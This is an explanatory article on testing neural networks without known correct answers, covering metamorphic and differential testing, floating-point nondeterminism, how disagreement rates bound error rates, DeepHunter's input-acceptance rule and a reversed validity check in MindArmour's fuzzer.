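# Testing deep learning models by inconsistency: prediction changes and numerical instability without known answers

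## What a test oracle is and why trained networks lack one

Inconsistency-based testing methods look for failures in deep learning models on inputs whose correct output nobody has recorded. The tester changes an input in a way that should not alter the answer, or runs the same computation in another way, and treats an unexpected difference between the outputs as a sign that something may be wrong. Both ideas come from testing ordinary programs such as compilers and graph algorithms. Testers of those programs also run out of known answers, though usually later than testers of neural networks do.

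A deep learning model, or neural network, is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training sets these parameters by fitting them to examples, so the function contains no human-written rules to check line by line. Testers have to work from its inputs and outputs, and sometimes from the intermediate values it computes.

### From an input to a label

The simplest model to test is a classifier, which gives each input one label from a fixed list. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters it as 784 numbers. A typical layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums through some simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one raw score for each label, the logit. A formula with the name softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

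$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the labels are cat, dog and fox, and a photograph gets logits of 2, 1 and −1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the classifier predicts "cat". Softmax preserves the ranking, so the label with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, in this case 1. For a margin of $m$, the winning label is $e^m$ times as probable as the runner-up, because the denominators cancel. The label cannot change if every logit moves by less than $m/2$, because the highest logit then falls by less than half the margin and every other logit rises by less than half. A label with a large margin can still be wrong. For example, a network can label a fox as a cat with a margin of 10.

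A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, scores every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Usually it picks at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Under greedy sampling it always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the output still varies in practice, for reasons to do with arithmetic.

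### The oracle problem

Testing requires a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Examples include a table of expected outputs and a person reading the screen. Formally, they treat the oracle as a partial function from the tester's actions and observations to true or false, which means some tests may have no verdict.

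The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding, for a given input, whether a system did what it should have done. The ground truth is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and nobody has it outside trivial cases. A practical oracle can differ from it in two ways. An unsound oracle accepts some incorrect behaviour and so misses failures, while an incomplete one rejects some correct behaviour and so raises false alarms. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

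A test oracle is hard to obtain for a trained network. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, define an inference error as a mismatch between what the model returns and what it should have returned, so finding one requires knowing the expected output. A sorting program can be checked against its specification, which requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input. Nobody can write a corresponding specification for "this array of pixels shows a cat", which is largely why people train a network for the task.

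Developers instead have a test set, a collection of inputs that people have labelled. It is a real oracle, but only for those inputs. If a tester makes ten thousand new pictures, someone has to label them, and Guo and colleagues describe such labels as costly and labour-intensive to get. The labels may also be wrong, or there may be no single right label. Seca (2021) writes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that in machine learning, unlike in ordinary software, the data is the oracle, and it does not always represent the problem correctly. One of the review's examples is a picture of a bucket of oranges, where the task is to name the most salient object. Both "bucket" and "oranges" are defensible, so a test set that records only one of them will mark a reasonable answer as an error. Seca also notes that a learning algorithm can be free of bugs and still produce a model that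 gives wrong results, so checking the training code cannot establish that the model is correct.

Testers without an oracle can have a language model judge the outputs, but that model is also a neural network without an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models produce for software. Hallucination, where the model asserts behaviour that the system does not exhibit, came up in 60 of them, and 44 observed it in their own results. Assertions that were missing or too weak to catch the faults they should came up in 38 studies, some of which were among the 60. These figures count the studies that mention each problem and do not measure how often it occurs.

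### Checking relations instead of answers

Testers can sometimes know how two outputs should be related without knowing what either should be. For example, few people could say what a program that computes sine to a hundred digits should return for $x = 1.234$. But $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ for every $x$, so a tester can run the program on $1.234$ and on $\pi - 1.234$ and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. A rule for how outputs should be related when inputs are related in a known way is called a metamorphic relation.

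Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of roads or cables. On a large network, confirming that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original problem, so they conclude that no practical oracle exists. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. And if the reported path passes through $v$, the shortest distances from $x$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $y$ must add up to the reported total. They planted a fault in such a program, which then returned a plausible distance of 34 between two nodes. Swapping the endpoints and splitting the path each exposed the fault.

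A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness, but usually a weak one. A sine program that returned 0.5 for every input would satisfy $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$. The relation gives what Barr and colleagues call a partial oracle, which can show that a program is wrong but not that it is correct.

Seca cites a distinction between necessary properties of an algorithm, whose violation means the algorithm is faulty, and expected properties, whose violation means only that the algorithm doesn't behave as its user expects. The sine identity is a necessary property. For a trained network, one expected property is that a slightly darker photograph of a cat still gets the label "cat". That expectation comes from what people mean by "cat", and the network's equations don't guarantee it, so a network can violate it even when all its code works as designed.

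Differential testing compares two programs on the same input. Suppose one implementation of sine adds up a series and another interpolates in a stored table. If they give different answers for 1.234, at least one of them needs checking. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) fed machine-generated programs to several C compilers and looked for different results. The method was attractive because computer time replaced the human effort of working out expected answers, and over millions of tests even rare disagreements add up to a steady supply of bugs.

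McKeeman called each disagreement a *candidate* for a bug. Two compilers can differ and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. The generated programs printed floating-point values to only a few significant digits, to hide harmless rounding differences in the later digits. This is an early and rather crude example of a tolerance, the largest difference between two outputs that a test still accepts. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since two implementations may share a mistake.

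### Fuzzing, and four kinds of oracle

Fuzzing is automated testing that repeatedly changes inputs, runs the system on them and keeps the ones that look useful. For example, if an input makes the system do something new, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed from which to make more inputs.

Fuzzing makes the oracle problem worse because it produces inputs in bulk. The easiest workaround is to look only for crashes, which are almost never correct behaviour. This approach is common. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 fuzz drivers, the small programs that pass generated inputs to the code under test, from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It found that 81.1% contained no functional oracle, meaning no check that the code did its job properly. Looking for crashes is close to useless for testing a classifier,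 because a network that mistakes a lorry for open sky still returns its answer without crashing.

A survey posted in August 2026 collected 125 studies of fuzzing AI systems and sorted them by the oracle they relied on.

| Kind of oracle | What it reports as a failure | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-based | Behaviour that breaks a stated rule, constraint or safety requirement | 44 |
| Differential | Different behaviour from comparable models, implementations, devices or versions | 35 |
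| Crash or exception | Crashes, failed assertions, abnormal termination | 26 |
| Inconsistency-based | Unexpected prediction changes, deviations in behaviour or numerical instability, without a known correct answer | 25 |

The counts add up to 130 because some studies use more than one kind. The choice of oracle depends on what the tester has available. People who test the software libraries and compilers that run neural networks can often find a second implementation to compare with, and tend to use differential and crash oracles. People who test a single trained model more often use rules or inconsistency. The survey's examples of inconsistency oracles are DeepHunter and DLRegion, two tools that search for changed predictions.

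An inconsistency-based oracle reports a failure when outputs that should agree do not, without requiring the correct output. Let $f(x)$ be the label a model gives the seed $x$, and let $T$ be a label-preserving change, meaning one that leaves the correct answer the same. The basic oracle reports a failure whenever $f(T(x)) \neq f(x)$. This difference is called a prediction change.

This is mostly a metamorphic relation under another name. The survey counts metamorphic relations among the specification-based oracles when it tallies the studies, but its table of concepts has an entry for "metamorphic or inconsistency-based" checks. Barr and colleagues had the same difficulty years earlier. They granted that metamorphic relations could count as specified oracles, but classified them as derived because testers usually infer the relations by inspecting the program. The person who assigned the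 survey's labels and the person who checked them initially agreed on 144 of 208 candidate studies. Overlapping oracle labels were among the causes of dispute, as were doubts about which studies belonged in the survey. The 25 studies in the bottom row are therefore a poor measure of how many researchers test by inconsistency, since many of the 44 in the top row may use the same method.

A more useful distinction is between two kinds of inconsistency. We can look for the first by running one model on two related inputs, $x$ and $T(x)$, with the arithmetic held fixed. Any difference then comes from the function the network has learned. We can look for the second by holding the input fixed and running the same computation in two ways, such as on different chips or at different numerical precisions. The function is mathematically the same both times, so any difference comes from how it is evaluated.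 *DiFR* (2025) deals with the second kind in checking that a provider really runs the model it advertises. Its verifier has to tolerate benign numerical differences between chips and software.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Two correct evaluations of the same function can differ because of how computers store numbers. A floating-point number is a kind of binary scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or roughly seven decimal ones. Because the number of digits is fixed, the numbers it can represent are close together near zero and farther apart at larger magnitudes. Neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000012 apart just above 1 and 8 apart around 100,000,000. When a result falls between two of these numbers, the computer rounds it to the nearest one, which introduces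 a small error called a rounding error.

Rounding happens after every operation, and so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic,

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

In the top line, the sum should be 100,000,001, but the format cannot represent that number. The sum rounds to 100,000,000, and the 1 is lost before the subtraction. In the bottom line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 is kept. These losses can accumulate. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 ten thousand times, one at a time, leaves the total unchanged, while adding the ten thousand ones together first gives the exact result, 100,010,000. No step in these sums is a bug, because each addition returns the closest number the format can represent.

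Number formats with fewer bits round more coarsely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 1.00012. The 32-bit format stores this value with an error below one ten-millionth, but both 16-bit formats commonly used for language models round it to 1.

Neural networks consist mostly of long sums of products, and graphics chips split those sums into pieces to work on many at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the standard mathematical libraries contain many routines for the same multiplication that group the additions differently, and choose among them according to the chip and the shape of the data. Two different chips may therefore use different routines. The possible error grows with the number of additions and with how much cancellation the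 sum involves, as the 100,000,000 example suggests. Some functions inside a network are also numerically unstable, meaning that the way they are computed magnifies small errors or produces values that are not numbers.

For most inputs, these numerical differences don't change the label. If each logit differs by at most 0.001 between two systems, the systems cannot disagree about any input whose margin is above 0.002. They can disagree when the margin is smaller, even if neither system is faulty. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. Reordering additions usually leaves the highest logit highest, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can swap their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text may have little in common with the other run.

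## What a disagreement between two predictions proves

A prediction change proves that the model has made an error if the seed $x$ and the changed input $x' = T(x)$ have the same correct label, $y$. Since the model gives the two inputs different labels, $f(x) \neq f(x')$, the labels cannot both equal $y$, and at least one of the predictions is wrong.

When a model gives different labels to two inputs that should have the same label, at least one prediction is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and a slightly darker copy "fox". The copy's label is wrong if the animal is a cat, the original's is wrong if it is a fox, and both are wrong if it is a dog.

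A tester can confirm that the labels differ by reading them, but whether the correct label stayed the same depends on what the pictures show, which running the model cannot establish. The premise also assumes that there is a single correct label. Seca's picture of a bucket of oranges has two, "bucket" and "oranges", so a change from the first to the second would not prove an error.

### How error rates limit the disagreement rate

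Let $E$ be the share of original inputs that the model gets wrong, $E'$ the share of changed inputs that it gets wrong, and $D$ the disagreement rate, meaning the share of pairs that get two different labels. If all the pairs are valid, every disagreeing pair contains at least one error, so there cannot be more disagreeing pairs than errors. There is a lower limit too. Whenever the model is right on one input of a pair and wrong on the other, the labels differ, and this must happen in at least $|E - E'|$ of the pairs. Together:

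$$|E - E'| \le D \le E + E'$$

A tester without labels can use the upper limit on $D$ as a lower limit on the errors. If $D$ is 10%, then $E$ and $E'$ add up to at least 10%, so the model gets at least 5% of the originals or at least 5% of the changed inputs wrong. $D$ doesn't set an upper limit on the errors, because a model that is wrong every time can still have a disagreement rate of zero.

When the two error rates are equal, $D$ can lie anywhere from 0 to $2E$. For example, a model that scores 80% on two wordings of the same questions may give the same wrong answers to the same fifth of them both times, so that it never disagrees with itself. It may also fail two fifths with no overlap, and then it disagrees with itself on 40% of the questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing questions typically changed language models'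 overall accuracy only modestly but flipped many individual answers between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. The models often got at least one wording of a question right, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but retrieved it unreliably.

### Seeds with known labels

If the tester knows that the model classifies the seed correctly, so that $f(x) = y$, then any disagreement after a valid change is an error on the changed input. A valid change leaves $y$ as the correct label, so a different prediction is wrong and an unchanged one is right. For these seeds and valid changes, the consistency check therefore gives the same result as comparing the prediction with the correct label.

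In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) state a version of this as a formal proposition. They define a similarity constraint as a limit on the change to an input that guarantees the correct label stays the same. A changed input that satisfies the constraint is then a failing test if the model's prediction differs from the seed's known label. They needed no labelled photographs because they made their seeds with a second network that draws a picture for a requested label. The guarantee is true by definition, but an actual constraint only approximates it. People judged that about 80% of the generated tests had kept their label.

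### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes one valid change to each of 1,000 pictures, and someone later labels everything.

| Prediction on the original | Prediction on the changed input | Pairs | Consistency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 895 | Passes |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same label | 30 | Passes |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | 5 | Flags |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Flags |
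| Right | Wrong | 55 | Flags |

The test flags 75 of the 105 pairs that contain an error and misses the other 30, in which the model gave the same wrong label twice.

The model is wrong on 50 originals (5%) and 90 changed inputs (9%), so the disagreement rate must lie between 4% and 14%. The actual rate is 7.5%, which is below the upper limit because the model gets both inputs wrong in some pairs. Each of the 30 pairs with the same wrong label twice adds two errors but no disagreement, and each of the 5 pairs with different wrong labels adds two errors but only one disagreement, so there are 65 fewer disagreements than errors.

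A tester who read each alarm as a failure on the changed input would be wrong about 15 of the 75. The tester could avoid this by starting only from the 950 seeds that the model gets right. All 55 alarms would then be errors on the changed input, and the test would miss no such errors among those seeds. But it would discard the other 50 seeds, whose changed versions contain another 35 errors.

Now add 20 pairs in which the change did alter the correct label, say by cropping out a cat and leaving only the dog beside it. The model gets both pictures right, so it gives them different labels and the test flags all 20. There are now 95 alarms, of which 20, or about 21%, are false. If $V$ is the share of invalid pairs, the upper limit becomes

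$$D \le E + E' + V$$

because an invalid pair can disagree without any error. Invalid pairs also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that went on answering "cat" after the cat had gone would have passed. Without labels, the tester sees only 95 alarms from 1,020 pairs, and has to have people check a sample to learn how many are false.

### What agreement hides

The 30 missed pairs are stable errors, in which the model is wrong in the same way before and after the change. More testing with the same change will not expose them. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, acknowledge that metamorphic testing inherently misses such errors and that finding them probably requires human labelling.

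Yuan and colleagues are mainly concerned with a less obvious case, in which the network gives the right label both times but for the wrong reasons. In one example, a network correctly labels a photograph "hummingbird" based on the bird's head and body. When the photograph is rotated by 90 degrees, the network still answers "hummingbird", but now relies on a flower whose outline resembles a hovering bird. Yuan and colleagues erased everything except the flower, and the answer stayed the same. This pair passes a consistency test, although the network no longer relies on the bird and will probably mislabel other pictures. Labels can also match by luck. With only two possible labels, a network that guesses at random has a 50% chance of matching its earlier answer.

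To catch such cases, Yuan and colleagues compared both the predictions and the parts of the picture behind them. They used a tool that scores each pixel's contribution to the label, grouped the high-scoring pixels into regions, and measured how much the regions overlapped before and after the change. The networks' predictions do seem to depend on these regions. Across ten networks, showing a network only those regions left more than 95% of its predictions unchanged, and masking them changed more than 91%. But overlap is a weaker oracle, because a low overlap does not prove that either label is wrong. A network could properly recognise an ambulance by its siren in one picture and its cross in another. The comparison also misses any shortcut that the network uses in both pictures.

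The extreme case is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. It passes every test that requires the label to stay the same when the input changes, so its disagreement rate is zero. But with ten equally common labels, it is right only 10% of the time. A perfect consistency score alone is therefore no evidence that a model works.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 language models on six sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The six lowest-scoring models averaged 24%, about what guessing would give. Random guessing would make their scores vary slightly, but four of the six had identical scores on all six sets to two decimals, and the other two each differed by 0.01 on one set. The six models belong to five families. They probably pick the same option number nearly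 every time, so each score is just the share of questions for which that option is correct.

A tester can expose a constant classifier by changing inputs in ways that should alter the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogues 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. The most common kind expects equivalent outputs, and the next most common expects a difference, for example after adding a negation or replacing an adjective with its antonym. A constant classifier fails every relation of the second kind. Stable errors are harder to expose, because a model can change its answer when a negation is added and still be wrong both times.

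### Disagreement between two training runs

Since stable errors cause no disagreement, a disagreement rate alone does not determine accuracy, the share of inputs a model gets right. In practice, though, the disagreement rate is sometimes surprisingly close to the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and counted how often the two gave different labels to the same unlabelled pictures. If both networks have error rate $E$, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0 to $2E$, but in these experiments it was close to $E$. The same limits apply to a metamorphic test, which compares one model's predictions on two inputs.

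The figures below are for a standard image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They are averages over 100 networks.

| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and initial parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
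| Order of the training pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

In the bottom two rows, the two networks learned from the same pictures, yet they disagreed almost as often as they were wrong. This is striking because such networks might be expected to make mostly the same mistakes and so rarely disagree.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training many networks and treating their votes as probabilities. This ensemble is calibrated if the vote shares match the facts, so that among pictures where 80% of the networks say "cat", 80% are cats. Take 100 such pictures, with "dog" as the only other label. Two networks drawn at random disagree on each picture with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, or on 32 of the 100 pictures on average. A random network is wrong, on average, on 20% of the 80 cats and 80% of the 20 dogs, which is also 16 + 16 = 32 pictures.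 The two rates are equal at every other vote share too, and therefore for all the pictures together, on average over training runs.

The disagreement rate no longer equals the error rate when the ensemble is poorly calibrated. If only 60 of the 100 pictures are cats, the networks still disagree on 32%, because their votes have not changed. But a randomly chosen network is now wrong on 12 cats and 32 dogs, an error rate of 44%. The networks in an overconfident ensemble disagree less often than they are wrong, so a tester who looked only at disagreement would overestimate the model's accuracy.

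Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using this result to avoid labelling is circular. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, so it is only as trustworthy as those probabilities. Checking their calibration on new data takes labels, which one could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues agree that the check takes labels, but suggest that one may be able to assume calibration on data like the training data.

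Kirsch and Gal's experiment makes even that look doubtful. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10's test pictures and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes pictures from another source. On both datasets, calibration got worse as the researchers included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Even so, the test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement, up to a constant offset. The empirical pattern seems more reliable than the theory offered for it, which is encouraging but means that nobody can predict when the pattern will fail.

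Disagreement does not match error on some unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly matched error except from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues more generally that methods that draw all their evidence from the tested model, including those based on agreement, become less reliable when the data shifts because the model's predictions become biased. It proposes adding a second, broadly trained model as outside evidence.

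Most of the supporting experiments also concern pictures and text. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network, partly from their neighbours. In a graph, unlike in a set of separate pictures, a shift in the data can spread from neighbour to neighbour, and how often linked nodes share a label can also change.

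### Invariance and accuracy across models

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, come closer to the metamorphic case, since they compare one model's predictions on an image and a changed version of it. They tested 150 image classifiers on eight test sets, turning the pictures by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or removing the colour. Their score for a pair is zero if the labels differ. If the labels agree, it is

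$$\sqrt{\hat{p} \cdot \hat{p}_t}$$

where $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_t$ are the probabilities the model gives its chosen label on the original and changed image. Agreement at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, for instance. The average over a test set needs no labels.

Models with higher scores were more accurate. The correlation between score and (rescaled) accuracy was above 0.915 for rotation and above 0.84 for colour removal, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. When three classifiers were tested on many differently corrupted versions of the same pictures, each was also more accurate on the versions where its score was higher, with correlations above 0.93.

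How closely disagreement tracks accuracy depends a lot on the score used. A basic consistency test counts only whether the labels agree. That count tracked accuracy clearly on ordinary test pictures, but less closely than the weighted score on unfamiliar ones. A common measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities did much worse. The strength of its correlation with accuracy was 0.86 on the ordinary pictures and no more than 0.3 on three harder sets.

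These correlations are good for ranking models, or for noticing that a model does worse on one batch of data than another. Converting a single score into an accuracy also requires labelled data, to fit the line relating the two. The correlations were measured only on the kinds of model in the sample, and Deng and colleagues warn that networks built specifically to ignore rotation may not fit the pattern. A constant classifier would not fit it either, because one that always gave the same label a probability of 1 would get a perfect score whatever its accuracy.

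### Consistency and correctness in language models

Lunardi and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question, then compared each tested model's accuracy with the share of questions it answered the same way in every wording. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, because many of the most consistent models were consistently wrong, so ranking the small models by consistency would have put some of the least accurate at the top.

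Testers often want to know whether a particular answer is right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how well consistency predicts this, using 16 language models and six benchmarks. They compared paraphrasing a question with their own method, which puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. For their own method, they sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the answers shifted.

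The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Paraphrased question | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High school statistics | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Short factual answers | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Programming | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Long factual answers | 0.828 | 0.873 |
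| Arithmetic word problems | 0.841 | 0.917 |

Consistency is a fairly good guide to correctness in arithmetic but close to useless in statistics, so a tester cannot assume that the link between consistency and correctness holds for a new task without checking. The strength of the link depends more on the task than on the type of change. In the Llama and Mistral families, the link was generally stronger in larger models, in line with what Lunardi and colleagues found.

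Stable errors help explain the statistics result. Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by the 16 models' accuracy and consistency. The statistics benchmark had a significant cluster of questions with low accuracy and high consistency, which they attribute to misconceptions the models share. Comparing several models might not expose these errors either, since models with the same misconception can give the same wrong answer.

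## Choosing input changes that should not alter the answer

A disagreement between predictions shows that the model made an error only if the input change did not alter the correct label. A tester therefore has to decide which changes to make, how strong to make them, and how to discard any that alter the label.

Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. A photograph of a cat turned upside down still shows a cat, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. Removing colour is safe when the model distinguishes cats from dogs, but not when it distinguishes ripe tomatoes from green ones. It also depends on the strength of the change. A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but at some larger angle, before 180 degrees, people start to disagree about which digit it is.

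Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, point out that a tiny change to an input rarely exposes a failure, while a large one produces more failures, but more of them are meaningless. DeepHunter, their fuzzing tool for neural networks, uses a fairly simple set of rules to keep changes between these extremes.

### DeepHunter's transformations and acceptance rule

DeepHunter uses eight image transformations. Four change pixel values without moving anything: contrast, brightness, blur and noise. The other four are geometric and move the pixels: translation (shifting the picture), scaling, shearing (slanting it) and rotation. At each step, the tool picks a transformation and its strength at random. Xie and colleagues assume that a single step does not alter what the picture shows, provided the tester has set sensible ranges for the strengths.

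Changes that each preserve the correct answer can alter it when combined. A fuzzer often uses the result of one change as the starting point for the next, so three rotations of 15 degrees add up to 45. DeepHunter therefore allows only one geometric transformation between a seed and any test made from it. It can repeat pixel-value transformations, but it limits their combined effect.

Let $n$ be the number of pixels in the picture, $c$ the number that have changed, and $m$ the largest change in any one pixel, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). DeepHunter accepts the changed picture if

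$$\begin{cases} m \le 255 & \text{when } c < \alpha n \\ m < 255\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants between 0 and 1. No pixel can change by more than 255, so the top line accepts everything. The idea is that people ignore a few specks, however bright, and also ignore a faint change across the whole picture.

In a 28 by 28 pixel image with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, up to 15 pixels may change by any amount, since 2% of the 784 pixels is 15.68. If 16 or more pixels change, each must change by less than $0.2 \times 255 = 51$ levels.

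Both halves of the rule can misclassify changes. The rule allows a stroke two pixels wide and seven long, since it changes only fourteen pixels, but that stroke could close the lower loop of a 5 and turn it into a 6. Random noise is very unlikely to draw it. The rule also forbids brightening every pixel by 60 levels, even though the digit stays readable.

Counting changed pixels makes sense only if the pixels of the two pictures correspond. If a white digit on a black background moves two pixels to the right, many pixels along its edges switch between black and white, although the digit is intact. After a geometric step, DeepHunter therefore compares new pictures with a reference image that has undergone the same step, instead of with the original seed. The rule then measures only the changes in pixel values. This comparison does not check the geometric step itself, whose safety depends entirely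 on the range of strengths allowed.

The paper defines the reference image inconsistently. In the formal definition, it is the picture just after the geometric step, including any earlier pixel-value changes. In the pseudocode, it is the original seed with only the geometric step applied. Suppose the tool brightens a picture by 40 levels, rotates it, and brightens it by another 40. The result differs from the reference by 40 levels under the formal definition and passes, but it differs by 80 under the pseudocode and fails. The pseudocode is the safer version to copy because it counts all the brightening against one limit.

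### A reversed check in MindArmour

The values 0.02 and 0.2 come from MindArmour, a security-testing toolkit for Huawei's deep learning framework MindSpore. Its fuzzer cites DeepHunter as its reference and has a function that checks whether a changed picture is valid. In the code MindSpore published for release 1.5, this function's two branches are swapped. When more than 2% of the values have changed, the function accepts any change below 256, which on the 0 to 255 scale means every change. When fewer have changed, it applies the limit of 51. The function's opening comment describes the rule correctly, so the swap looks like a mistake.

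| Change to a 28 × 28 picture | Published rule | MindArmour code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels, each by 40 levels | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 pixels, each by 200 levels | Accepts | Rejects |
| 300 pixels, each by 40 levels | Accepts | Accepts |
| 300 pixels, each by 200 levels | Rejects | Accepts |

The function would accept a plain white square produced by transforming a handwritten 7. The fuzzer gives every picture it accepts the seed's label and reports the model's accuracy against those labels. It would therefore count any prediction other than 7 as an error, lowering the reported accuracy even though the picture no longer shows a 7.

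The mistake was still in the project's master branch in February 2026. The same reversed lines appear in MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing 源代码* ("source code"), which reproduces that branch.

A proper repair would swap the branches back and also add the missing reference image. Without it, MindArmour compares each picture only with its immediate parent. Pictures that raise the fuzzer's coverage score become new seeds, so five successive brightenings of 50 levels could each pass and together turn a black background almost white. The function also compares a rotated picture with its unrotated parent. If only the branches were corrected, it would reject most rotations of a digit, because they change many pixels by more than 51 levels.

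The limits also assume pixel values from 0 to 255, but the usage example in the master branch's documentation has pictures with values from 0 to 1. MindSpore's *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing*, a tutorial for the same fuzzer, likewise sets bounds of 0 and 1 for some of its changes. On that scale the differences stay far below 51, so the function accepts everything, whichever way round its branches are. A tester can catch all of these faults with little effort by first giving the filter a few pictures it should reject, such as a blank one, in the same format as the real test.

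### How often generated tests are invalid

Even with a working filter, many generated tests are invalid. The most informative study, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input may still have lost its original label. For example, if a change turns a 5 into a clear 1, the image is still a valid digit, but a test that expects "5" is wrong.

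Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three image classifiers and showed the generated pictures to 220 people recruited online, with two people judging each picture. The seed pictures showed the digit 5 for two of the classifiers and pizza for the third. The table gives the results for handwritten digits and for house numbers cropped from street photographs. "Valid" is the share of pictures that both people could label, excluding pictures that only one of them could label. "Label kept" is the share of valid pictures to which people still gave the seed's label.

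| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten: valid | Handwritten: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by faint noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, by lighting and patches | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside an image generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
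| Sinvad | The input to an image generator | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |

The generators kept only the tests that the classifier seemed to fail, so these figures cover only apparent errors. Of the apparent errors Sinvad found on house numbers, only about 8% (90% of 9%) were real, because it mostly made convincing pictures of other digits.

These results are for a single digit, and house numbers are hard for people to read too. The two assessors disagreed about whether the picture was valid for 24% to 32% of the house numbers, depending on the generator. DLFuzz's noise is faint and preserved nearly every handwritten label, so it seems unlikely that it changed the labels of half the house numbers. Some of those pictures were probably too blurred or crowded to read reliably before the noise was added. When the seeds may be hard to read, a tester should have people label the unchanged seeds as well.

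*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets its human evaluators answer "unsure" when a picture is unclear, and reports the share of such answers as a separate ambiguity score. This is sensible because doubtful tests are then not counted as failures or false alarms.

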